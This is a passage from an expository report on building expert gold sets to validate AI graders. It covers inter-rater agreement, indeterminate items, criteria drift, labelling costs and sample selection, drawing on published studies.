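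Both psychiatrists judged the note sufficient in 81% of cases and insufficient in 9%, and they disagreed on the other 10%. Cohen's kappa was lower than this 90% agreement, at 0.593, because they judged most notes sufficient and would often have agreed by chance. When at least one of them judged a note insufficient, the other agreed less than half the time. When both judged a note sufficient, they chose exactly the same diagnosis 79.9% of the time, and diagnoses from the same broad group of disorders 89.5% of the time.

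The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Safe-Psych used real notes and a yes-or-no question, while Jafari and colleagues used invented prompts and a five-point scale. But psychiatrists with different outlooks can agree more easily on whether a note contains enough information than on how an AI should behave. This suggests splitting a contested factor into narrower questions, such as whether the response says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A and C should give nearly the same answers to these. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the guideline's author could decide that once, instead of each psychiatrist deciding it 360 times.

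### Scoring a grader on indeterminate items

Experts still disagree on some items after correcting their mistakes because the guideline supports more than one label. A company can drop these indeterminate items from the gold set, accept any of the supported labels as correct, record the distribution of the experts' labels, or amend the guideline so that only one label is right. This choice can change which grader scores higher.

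Suppose five experts label 100 replies about weak business plans and agree unanimously on 80. The other 20 replies mention the missing costs only in the last line, and on each of these, three experts choose "acceptable" and two choose "violation". A lenient grader matches the experts on 72 of the 80 unanimous replies and passes all 20 disputed ones, while a strict grader matches them on 74 and flags all 20.

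| Treatment of the 20 open replies | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the majority label as correct | 92% | 74% |
| Drop them | 90% | 92.5% |
| Accept either label | 92% | 94% |
| Give credit in proportion to the experts' votes | 84% | 82% |
| Amend the guideline to make them violations, then grade again | 88% | 94% |

The last row shows the result if the lenient grader, after reading the new clause, flags 16 of the 20 and labels the clear replies as before. Treating the majority label as correct puts the lenient grader 18 points ahead, even though it is slightly less accurate on the replies that the guideline settles. Its whole lead comes from labeling the unsettled replies the same way as three of the five experts.

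*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of a study of models that judge toxic comments and other content, found the same kind of reversal. When each rater had to pick one label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on the toxicity task and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first. The final version of the paper reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual single-label method chose graders that performed up to 31% worse.

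Asking each expert for a single label discards information. In the example, all five experts may think both labels are reasonable and have picked one only because the form required it. Or three may be sure the reply complies and two equally sure it doesn't. The recorded votes are three to two either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of such votes can distinguish the two situations unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one label fits.

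Their preferred remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every label they would accept, and the company can compare the share of raters who accept each label with the same figures for the grader. A company that already has a large set of single picks can collect both kinds of answer on a small part of the set and use them to estimate the rest. In their experiments, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item.

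These results depend partly on an assumption about how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other. The existing datasets contained only people's single picks, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values. When they assumed that raters would rarely have accepted the other label, comparing the grader's spread of labels with the raters' spread worked nearly as well as their own method.

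The ticks also help identify the cause of a disagreement. If most experts tick both labels on last-line warnings, the guideline probably has a gap, and the authors should amend it and relabel similar items. If each expert ticks one label and they conflict, someone should first check for accidental errors. Any conflict that remains probably comes from a difference in outlook. The company can record how many experts chose each label and why, until the authors decide which view to adopt.

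Dropping the open replies is a reasonable way to test whether a grader can apply the clear parts of a guideline, as long as the company reports that it dropped a fifth of the set. But neither dropping them nor accepting either label helps predict what training will reward, because the grader will still have to pass or flag last-line warnings during training.

The reply that congratulates the user and offers a critique later is harder to resolve. If the authors side with the investor, the reply is a violation and a grader that passes it is wrong. If they side with the coach, the reply is acceptable and a grader that fails it is wrong. If they aren't ready to choose, the gold set should keep both labels, and the company could send similar replies to a person during training instead of relying on the grader's tendencies.

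## How experts' criteria change while they grade

An expert can also disagree with their own earlier labels. Suppose one of the guideline's authors labels 200 replies to users with weak business plans. The guideline requires replies to point out serious flaws but doesn't define how specific the criticism must be. At first the author passes replies that say only "the finances need some work". After about a hundred replies, several of which name the missing cost estimate, the author decides that the vague ones are useless and starts marking them as violations.

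Criteria drift is a change in a person's own criteria caused by grading examples. It limits how well a model grader can score against that person's labels. Suppose a guideline author grades 200 replies for flattery, passing vague replies in the first half but flagging them in the second. If each half contains 15 vague replies, a grader that treats all 30 alike will get 15 wrong whichever label it gives them, so it can't score above 92.5%. Drift can also distort comparisons between assistants. If an older assistant wrote the first hundred replies and a newer one wrote the rest, the newer one will appear to flatter more, even though both were vague equally often.

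### Telling drift from other changes

Labels can change over time for several other reasons. The easiest way to tell these reasons apart is to have the expert label some items twice without seeing the earlier labels.

| Cause | What changes | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria drift | The expert's own criteria | Labels on repeated items mostly move in one direction, and the expert can state the new rule |
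| Random inconsistency | Nothing lasting | Labels on repeated items move in both directions about equally |
| Fatigue | The expert's attention | Mistakes increase late in a session and decrease after a break |
| Official change to the guideline | The written rule | Labels change from the date of the new version |
| Change in the items | The mix of replies | The share of violations changes, but repeated items keep their labels |

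Several of these often happen at once. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbot answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluent wording. But the researchers also changed the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the evaluators may have changed their criteria or just found the later rounds harder.

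### Nine experts and 200 pages

Researchers measured this kind of change well before anyone called it criteria drift. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam email, which can make their labels inconsistent. In one of their experiments, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. The experts gave the same label both times to 81.7% of pages on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*). Six of the nine experts' labels shifted significantly on a chi-square test of symmetry.

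The 81.7% doesn't show by itself that anyone's criteria had moved. An expert with fixed criteria who makes occasional slips would also contradict some earlier labels. But if slips are equally common in both sessions, they should turn "yes" into "no" about as often as "no" into "yes". A test of symmetry checks whether they do. With two possible labels, if *b* pages went from "yes" to "no" and *c* pages went from "no" to "yes", the statistic is

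χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Random slips would push χ² above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. An expert with 81.7% consistency changed the labels of about 37 of the 200 pages. If 19 labels changed in one direction and 18 in the other, χ² is 0.03, which is consistent with random slips. If 27 changed in one direction and 10 in the other, χ² is 7.8, and the expert has probably become stricter or more lenient. With 37 changes, the smallest significant imbalance is 25 to 12.

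At that threshold, the test would wrongly flag about one in 20 experts whose criteria had not changed. Six out of nine is therefore strong evidence of a systematic change, but the test cannot identify the cause. An expert who was tired in the second session and rejected anything doubtful would produce lopsided changes too. The test can also miss drift, because an expert who became stricter about shops and more lenient about blogs might change dozens of labels with no overall shift. Two sessions are too few to show whether the experts' ideas changed while they were labelling or in the four weeks between sessions.

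### Duplicate documents

Search researchers found similar inconsistency in existing labels. The document collections used at TREC, the conference that hosted the Legal Track, often contain duplicate documents because newswires repeat stories and websites have mirror copies. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson used these duplicates to check whether assessors were consistent. They counted only pairs in which the assessor had called at least one copy relevant, which left out the many plainly irrelevant pairs. Assessors had labelled 15% to 19% of the counted pairs inconsistently, depending on the collection. In one collection, the figure rose to 24% with three grades of relevance instead of two. Most of the contradictions on the three-grade scale were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", so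 labels near the borderline were the least stable.

Assessors contradicted themselves more often when they had judged more documents between two copies of the same document. In the TREC-6 collection, the copies were an average of 133 documents apart when the judgments were inconsistent and 32 apart when they were consistent. Inconsistent pairs were farther apart on average in all five collections, and the difference was significant in three. Judging a similar document shortly before the second copy seemed to remind assessors how they had judged the first. Scholer and colleagues conclude that assessors either forgot their criteria or changed them. Both would become more likely as more documents separated the copies, so the duplicates cannot show which happened.

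They also found a short-lived influence they call inertia. Assessors tended to repeat the label they had just given, so two copies of the same document could get different labels because of the documents that came before them.

Scholer and colleagues also found a difference between early and late judgments that may come from the documents rather than from drift. They ranked search systems twice, first using the relevant documents that assessors had read early and then using those read late. The two rankings were quite different, with a Kendall's tau of 0.40 to 0.70, which in most collections was clearly lower than when the documents were split at random. But assessors read the documents in order of ID number, which in the older collections grouped them by news source. The early and late halves therefore contained different material, and the systems may have handled one source better than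 another.

### A research idea rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to measure drift directly by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each session came from a language model. The seventh was written by a human and appeared in both sessions, which the participants had not been told to expect.

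Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual ratings were much less steady than the average, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.586 between the two sessions. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently distinguish the change from noise. Despite the paper's title, these figures are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift.

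Each researcher also rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight each quality carried in the overall score. The weights hardly changed between sessions, so the researchers apparently kept valuing the same qualities but were unsure how much of each an idea had.

Between the sessions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model grader to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second session. The improvement in ratings disappeared when they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. This is a reason not to treat one round of labels as permanent, but the correction relied on a single repeated idea per person, and the average change on that idea was uncertain. Several repeated ideas would have made the correction more precise.

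### The study that named criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each used it for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on a task that the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known entities from each and described them in a sentence.

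Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output that contained an exception. After seeing that outputs varied in how many proper nouns they contained, both decided that only most of the entities should be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote "Nike" without the symbol, and wondered which of these the rule against hashtags was meant to forbid. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

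Of the two participants who had relaxed the proper-noun rule, one twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. Consistency is normally good in labelling, but here it produced labels based on a criterion the participant no longer held, and a developer reading them later couldn't have known this. It would have been better to change the earlier grades, which EvalGen allowed.

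Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade but work out their criteria by grading. Their evidence is qualitative. They did not have participants label the same outputs twice, so they could not estimate how many labels drift would change. The study also had few participants, and most were judging a task that wasn't their own and whose results they would never use. They had written their criteria minutes earlier or accepted the tool's suggestions. People who wrote a guideline that their company argued over for months might drift less, but neither this study nor the experiments on pages, documents and research ideas observed such people.

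### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked separately at the criteria people write before and after seeing model answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. The participant then read three answers from different language models and added or refined criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

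The experts wrote most of their specialist criteria from the prompt alone. Dietitians, for instance, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein before seeing any answer. After reading the models' answers, the experts tended to add criteria about presentation. The dietitians initially had no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each after reading the answers. Both groups of experts mentioned visual formatting only at that stage.

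Experts wrote some of the later criteria in response to mistakes in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria described something the answers already did. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Criteria from experts, ordinary users and models became more alike at this stage because they all described the same three answers.

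Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the change in criteria is real drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a standard becomes too closely tailored to the examples at hand. Their experiment cannot settle the question. They asked everyone to refine or add criteria after reading the answers, so some participants may have added criteria simply to comply. A comparison group that spent another 15 minutes on the prompt alone would have shown how many of the additions came from reading the answers. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria led to better grading.

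### Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They reason that written criteria cover the outputs their writer imagined, but real outputs include others. Some criteria also depend on the range of outputs. One participant wanted to decide what counted as too long by looking at the lengths of a whole batch, because unusually long outputs often had other faults, such as rambling.

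This argument rests on the observation that people did not fix their criteria in advance, which does not show that they could not have. With more time and a task they cared about, the practitioners might have anticipated the hashtag problem. The dietitians' sugar limits show that experts can draw much of a standard from experience before any answer exists. A rule about length could also come from asking users how much they are willing to read, without looking at any outputs.

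The word "completely" is still hard to dispute, because no guideline covers every case and a new assistant may produce kinds of reply that the old one didn't. Authors therefore have good reason to expect revisions, but a gold set can still have stable criteria, because authors can change their criteria while they explore and then apply one version to every item.

### Discovery or accommodation

A guideline author's later criteria may be better or worse than the earlier ones. Sometimes an example helps the author see what they meant all along, and the early labels need correcting. But the author may instead lower or bend the standard to fit what models happen to produce. In that case the early labels were better, and regrading them under the new criteria would spread the error to the whole gold set.

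The author who stopped passing "the finances need some work" probably discovered that vague replies don't serve the clause's purpose, which is to help users learn what is wrong with their plans. Suppose instead that nearly every reply leaves the missing costs until the last line. After grading 80 of these, the author finds a reply that mentions the costs in its middle paragraph frank by comparison, and passes it despite having meant to require the warning at the start. A model grader that matched the author's later labels would reward the assistant for being slightly less evasive than usual.

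The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks like accommodation, since the participants relaxed the rule after seeing that the model often broke it. But it could also have been discovery, if they realised that one common noun in a list would do no harm. Which it was depends on what they wanted the lists for, and since the task wasn't their own, they may not have had a use in mind.

To test for accommodation, a company could have some authors grade replies from an assistant that buries its warnings, and others grade replies from one that leads with them. Both groups would then grade the same mixed set. If the first group were more lenient, their standard would depend on what they had read before. In a related check, Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the ideas a person had just read did not significantly affect their rating of the repeated idea. But at most six ideas came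 before it in a session, and the researchers could not rule out a slower adjustment between sessions.

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered both possibilities in *RubricCraft*, a system run entirely by models. It writes grading criteria for spreadsheet tasks by comparing several attempts at the same task. In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt enters formulas, while another pastes in the correct numbers, which won't update when the data change. The original criteria give both attempts full marks, but comparing them reveals the missing criterion. The system adds it, grades the same attempts again and freezes the criteria once they pass its checks.

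RubricCraft's finished criteria passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for criteria that a model wrote from the task and its starting spreadsheet. This is weak evidence for learning from attempts, because RubricCraft also had a more carefully designed prompt and information from the reference solutions. Most of its criteria needed no revision after the first draft, and revising them against a single attempt did not change the grading.

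The revisions prompted by attempts from three different models are more informative. Reviewing agents checked 19 of them and judged that 11 improved the criteria, four made no difference and four made them worse. The reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so a mismatch between it and the attempts was often a sign of a real fault. But one of the harmful revisions accepted a mistake that all three models had made. When every attempt fails a criterion, the criterion may be unreasonable or every attempt may be bad. Comparing the attempts cannot show which, so someone has to check the criterion against the purpose of the task.

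### Whether the criteria settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that drift stops once people have graded enough, because their participants were adjusting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs would prompt new adjustments. They compare graders to courts, whose standards also never fully settle as new cases arrive. One participant's remark that people "know a bad output when they see it" echoed a Supreme Court justice's line about obscenity in a 1964 case. Shankar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued that such a judgement can be rational, and that a judge may reasonably give the best answer available now and keep thinking.

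The comparison with courts is a good defence of experts who change their minds, but courts have safeguards that a thumbs-down lacks. Judges usually publish their reasons, so lawyers can see when a standard has changed and argue about whether it should have. Court cases also need an answer when they are heard, and a later change in the standard seldom reopens them. A gold set combines labels from different times into one score, which nobody has to do with a court's decisions. Early labels given under a criterion the expert has since abandoned are therefore a problem, even if each was reasonable at the time.

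Shankar and colleagues also make a comparison with teachers, who often update a marking scheme as they find common errors, and then regrade. Szymanski and colleagues cite the opposite advice from education, to write the scheme before reading any student's work so that the work doesn't influence the standard. England's exam boards do some of each, since they give real answers their definitive marks before the main marking begins.

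There is little evidence on whether experts' criteria eventually settle. The stable weights in the study of research ideas suggest that people's priorities can last while their judgement of individual cases varies. But that study gave everyone the same eight qualities to rate, so nobody could add a new one, as five of the EvalGen participants did. The nine experts who labelled pages did so only twice, and it would take at least a third session to show whether their changes were slowing down.

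A company can measure how much its guideline's criteria change during grading by counting how many its authors add or reinterpret in each batch of, say, 25 replies. If two or three batches pass without a change, the criteria have probably settled for that kind of reply, though they could change again with a new assistant.

### Remedies and their costs

Authors can guard against accommodation by writing down their criteria before they read any replies, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts. A dated list takes perhaps an hour to write and does not have to be final. If an author later wants to relax a rule, the other authors can compare the change with the list and ask whether the guideline's purpose supports it.

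A pilot round exposes gaps in the criteria. One participant in the EvalGen study said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The pilot replies should come from several assistants, since replies that all share a fault make that fault look normal. Most of the pilot labels will be thrown away. The guideline authors can relabel these replies later, but they will have worded the criteria with them in mind, so the replies may be easier for a model to grade correctly than new ones.

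Grouping similar replies helps during the pilot. Kulesza and colleagues let people sort the items under each label into named groups, such as "cat poster" or "lions" when deciding what counts as a picture of a cat, and move a whole group if they changed their minds. People revised their labels more often with this method than with ordinary labelling, and ended up more consistent. Search assessors who found documents through their own queries labelled 8% of duplicate pairs inconsistently, compared with 16% for assessors who read in ID order. Those who used queries probably saw similar documents close together. *Who's Keeping Score?*, a 2026 paper on a scoring tool called Attune, adds that people should also compare items across groups, because a scoring rule has to separate good items from bad ones as well as describe what the good ones share. A drawback of grouping is that one wrong decision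 can mislabel the whole group.

Grading each criterion separately makes drift easier to locate. If an author marks a reply as specific, honest and polite in three separate boxes, a change in what counts as specific affects only one of them. Three of the EvalGen participants asked to grade this way because they struggled to keep all the criteria in mind at once. But separate grading takes more work, since 200 replies with five criteria need 1,000 judgements. The labels may also be less precise than they look. Evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues often conflated criteria that were supposed to be distinct, such as correctness and relevance.

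A short reason next to each label takes less work and would have exposed the two grades that a participant gave only for consistency. Reasons also reduce the work of regrading. If an author changes the criterion for how specific criticism must be at the 120th reply, all 119 earlier labels are in doubt. But if the reasons show that only 18 of those labels depended on specificity, the author can reread those 18 replies and spot-check some of the others, since authors may not always know why they chose a label.

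Once the pilot stops producing changes, the authors can freeze the criteria and label the whole gold set in a new random order. Random order doesn't prevent drift, but it keeps drift from falling mainly on one assistant's replies. The authors will still have new ideas during this final pass. They should write these down for the next version of the guideline, label the reply under the frozen criteria if those are enough to decide the label, and otherwise mark it as indeterminate. Some labels will then follow a rule the authors already want to replace. This causes the same discomfort the EvalGen participant felt, but here the written record explains the label. When the authors officially adopt a new rule, they will have to relabel the items it affects.

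Repeating some items within the final pass shows whether an author's criteria stayed fixed, but 30 repeated replies are enough to detect only severe drift, not moderate drift. At 80% consistency, an author will change about six of the 30 labels. Even if five of those changes go in one direction and one in the other, the split could easily be chance; only six changes in the same direction would be statistically significant. Authors may also remember striking replies and repeat their old labels.

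The authors should also record their own labels before seeing the model grader's verdicts, as with its explanations, or their criteria may drift towards the grader's. Experts who review disagreements, as in OpenAI's loop, may start to find the model's reading natural. Hiding the verdicts doesn't prevent the authors' criteria from shifting to fit the replies themselves, because they have to read the replies to label them.

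## What expert labels cost and which cases they are spent on

A gold set takes more expert time than one careful reading of each item, because it also needs pilot rounds, repeated items and relabelling. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work out the price of one set. The study tested whether language models could apply the US guidelines for treating lung cancer. Twelve oncologists and one doctor in specialist training traced 121 patients' notes through the guidelines' decision tree, recording each step up to the recommended treatment.

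The notes averaged about 55,000 characters, and each took 46.5 minutes to label. At $500 an hour, a label cost about $390 and the whole set about $47,000:

121 × (46.5 / 60) × $500 ≈ $46,900

These readings add up to 94 hours, but Unell and colleagues put the total at more than 130, which would cost at least $65,000. Second labels for 11 of the notes account for about nine of the extra hours. Some of the rest probably went to meetings to settle disagreements.

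Physicians disagreed on four of those 11 notes. One disagreement arose because a physician got the cancer stage wrong, and another came from an assumption about the patient's history. The other two were about whether the patient's care had followed the guidelines, and the team left those notes out of the benchmark. Only one physician labelled each of the remaining 110 notes, so similar problems there would have gone unnoticed. A second label for every note would have raised the reading cost to about $94,000, and having a third physician then read four notes in every 11 would have brought the total to about $111,000.

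The team also banned the physicians from using AI and enforced the ban with time-tracking software that took periodic screenshots. This adds to the cost, but labels copied from a model would be useless for testing that model.

### Where the hours go

Labeling the replies about weak business plans also takes expert time, though on a smaller scale. If two guideline authors each need five minutes to label a reply, each reply takes ten minutes of expert time.

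| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| One author labels 200 replies | 16.7 |
| The other author labels the same replies | 16.7 |
| Both discuss 30 disputed replies for ten minutes each | 10.0 |
| Both relabel 20 replies after a change to the guideline | 3.3 |
| Total | 46.7 |

The first set of labels accounts for only about a third of the time. The authors' time is also worth more than their pay, because few other people can decide what an unclear clause means, and the authors can't work on the guideline while they are labelling. Leaving the labelling to subject-matter experts, as Pinterest does, saves the authors' time, but somebody then has to train and check those experts.

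### The sizes and prices of other sets

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to check single facts in medical conclusions, some of them written by AI. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work written by a language model. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, PhD-level labellers decided whether reports met a list of criteria. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, two law graduates decided whether people's questions contained enough information to answer.

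| Material | Size | Labellers | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer notes | 121 notes | 13 physicians, mostly one per note | 46.5 minutes per note | $47,000 to $65,000 |
| Facts in medical conclusions | 129 facts for one task and 119 for another | Two doctors per fact, a third for disputes | 6 minutes per fact | Not published |
| Legal work | 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons | 51 lawyers | 4.7 minutes per score, 1.9 per comparison (medians) | $48,500 at assumed rates |
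| Research reports | 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion | Two labellers per pair, a third for disputes | Not published | Not published |
| Legal questions | 800 questions | Two law graduates | 2.3 minutes per question in total | $450 |

Hours are a better basis for comparison than dollars because hourly rates vary so much. The law graduates earned $15 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued large-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and other lawyers' at $125, although many of the lawyers worked for free. At those rates, their total of $48,500 for 242 hours implies that about 21 hours came from large firms and made up more than 40% of the value.

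Reading takes most of the time, so a set takes less time to label if several labels can come from one reading. Jung and colleagues built both of their sets around the same 13 AI-written conclusions. For one set, doctors checked up to ten facts from each of these conclusions against a single medical review. For the other, they checked the facts in that review's own conclusions against the AI-written one. At six minutes per fact, two doctors would still have needed about 50 hours, and a third would have needed about six more to settle the 60 or so disagreements. The research reports share readings even more, with 3,695 pairs from only 12 reports, or about 308 per report. But a grader that misinterprets one report may get dozens of its criteria wrong, so those pairs are much weaker evidence than the same number from separate reports.

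Some gold labels also can't be used to test the grader because they serve as examples in its prompt. Jung and colleagues used six labelled facts for each task this way, so they had to leave those facts out of the evaluation.

Asking experts to compare pieces of work instead of scoring them also saves time. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took less than half as long to choose the better of two pieces of work as to score one against a list of criteria. Their choices also matched the intended order of quality more often (67% of the time, compared with 54% for scores). But the better work was usually longer, and a follow-up test suggested that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for it. Comparisons also can't replace gold labels for violations, because the better of two flattering replies may still break the rule.

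Crowd and model labels are much cheaper than expert labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 per example for three crowd workers to mark which features of a product or service a text praised or criticised. The model that graded the research reports cost about 27 cents per report. Neither task is comparable to reading a cancer patient's history, but the price gap explains why companies use experts mainly to check other labellers.

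### Choosing what experts see

Experts can label only a small share of the replies a grader will judge. A random sample represents everyday use best, but it may contain very few violations. If one reply in 50 is a violation, 200 random replies will include about four, which is too few to give a useful estimate of a grader's recall.

A stratified sample avoids this by taking a set number of items from each of several groups. For example, the experts could label 100 replies that the grader flagged and 100 that it passed. They would see many more violations than in a random sample, but the flagged replies would be heavily overrepresented.

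A company that wants to improve its grader may prefer to have experts label replies where a small change would flip the grader's verdict. It can find candidates by running the grader several times and picking the replies on which its verdicts vary. For most of the models that Unell and colleagues tested on cancer notes, answers that stayed the same across ten runs were more likely to be right. But for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between consistency and choosing the right treatment was only 0.13. A grader can make the same mistake every time, and experts who see only the cases where its verdicts vary will miss that mistake.

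In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other models to choose a representative sample. They draw 20 random sets of items and measure how well the grader agrees with several other models on each. Experts then label the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the whole collection. On average, this needed 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling for the same error. In one medical example, 25 labels were enough where random sampling needed 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

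The saving is less dependable for a company that draws only one sample. The method's average error over 40 trials was lower than that of random sampling in 84% of comparisons, but in single trials its error was lower only 54% of the time, and with 50 labels the two methods were about even. The estimate can also be biased because the models influence which items the experts see. The method assumes that a set with typical agreement among the models will also have typical agreement between the grader and people. That assumption may fail if all the models misread the same clause.

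### Pinterest's search for unfamiliar content

Pinterest prioritises expert labelling of images that are least like those already in its gold set. Tian and colleagues convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They then train a model, built from many small decision trees, to estimate from an image's embedding the probability that the image is already in the set. New candidates come from user reports and samples of what users see, and those with the lowest probabilities get priority. After the experts have labelled them, Pinterest publishes a new version of the set and uses it to guide the next selection.

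If a gold set about flattery consisted mostly of replies about business plans, choosing cases unlike those already in the set would favour a reply about somebody's first novel. It could easily miss a reply that waits until its last line to mention costs missing from a business plan. That reply may look much like the others about business plans, even if none of them raises the question of where a warning should go. Choosing cases for their novelty can also give experts items that are merely strange.

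Tian and colleagues describe the gold set's content with two measures. One is semantic coverage, the share of 256 broad groups of similar images that have at least one image in the set. A set with images from 192 groups has 75% coverage.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the mix of groups in the gold set differs from the mix on the platform. If *P* is a group's share of the gold set, *Q* is its share of the platform's content and *M* is the average of the two, then

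JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

with each sum running over all the groups. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no group in common. For example, if there were only two groups, split 90 to 10 on the platform and 50 to 50 in the gold set, the divergence would be about 0.15. Pinterest doesn't try to bring this to zero, since its gold set favours rare content on purpose.

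### Google's advertising study

Google applied boundary selection to advertisements for both training and evaluation. In the method that Krause and Chang (2025) describe in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model first labels a large number of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. The method then groups similar ads separately under each label. Where groups with different labels overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads that the model labelled differently, and experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs, the method prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads.

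Krause and Chang split the expert labels at random. They used one part to measure how well the current model agreed with the experts and the other to train the next version, which then helped to choose more ads. They stopped when agreement no longer improved, after six rounds on an easier task and five on a harder one.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads for training | About 400 | About 250 |
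| Expert-labelled ads for evaluation | About 250 | About 150 |
| Crowd labels for training the comparison model | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model's kappa with experts after crowd training | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model's kappa with experts after expert training | 0.56 | 0.38 |

(Krause and Chang also give the number of training ads for the easier task as 450.)

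A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts much better after training on a few hundred expert labels than after training on 100,000 crowd labels. The difference was almost zero for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Both models are very small by current standards, and neither agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another. Krause and Chang report even larger reductions in data for Google's production models, but give no accuracy figures for them.

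The study doesn't show that expert labels alone caused the improvement. The expert-labelled ads were chosen because they were borderline, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% in the crowd data. To separate these effects, Google could have had crowd workers label the same few hundred ads and trained another model on their labels.

The evaluation is also a poor measure of everyday accuracy, because it used ads that models had difficulty classifying. Less than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait. Crowd workers probably agree with experts more often on ordinary ads than on these, where agreement was 0.59 and 0.41. The random split may also have put one ad from a similar pair in the training set and the other in the evaluation set, which would make the evaluation easier. Keeping each pair together would prevent this.

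### Why hard cases misstate everyday accuracy

Suppose a grader will judge 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are borderline. Experts label 100 of each, and the company compares two graders.

| | Easy replies correct | Borderline replies correct | Score on the gold set | Estimated everyday accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 98 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 81.5% | 94.7% |
| Grader B | 94 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 89.5% | 93.1% |

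Borderline replies make up half of the gold set but only a tenth of the replies the graders will score in everyday use, so the set understates both graders' accuracy there and ranks them in the wrong order.

The company can correct the scores because it knows how likely each reply was to enter the gold set. An easy reply had a 1 in 90 chance of being chosen, so each labelled one represents 90 replies, while each borderline one represents ten. Grader A's estimated accuracy is therefore (98 × 90 + 65 × 10) / 10,000, or 94.7%. The company should also look at the two groups separately, because Grader B is still much better on borderline replies and may be the better choice if mistakes there do more damage.

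Reweighting reduces precision because a mistake on an easy reply now counts nine times as much as one on a borderline reply. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 122, so the 200 labels estimate everyday accuracy about as precisely as 122 random ones would.

The correction works only if every reply had some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance. If the experts had labelled only borderline replies, the company couldn't use weighting to estimate how the graders handle easy ones. Pinterest can't use this method to estimate everyday accuracy from a score on gold items that came from user reports, because nobody knows the probability that a user will report a particular image.

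### Pinterest's prevalence estimates

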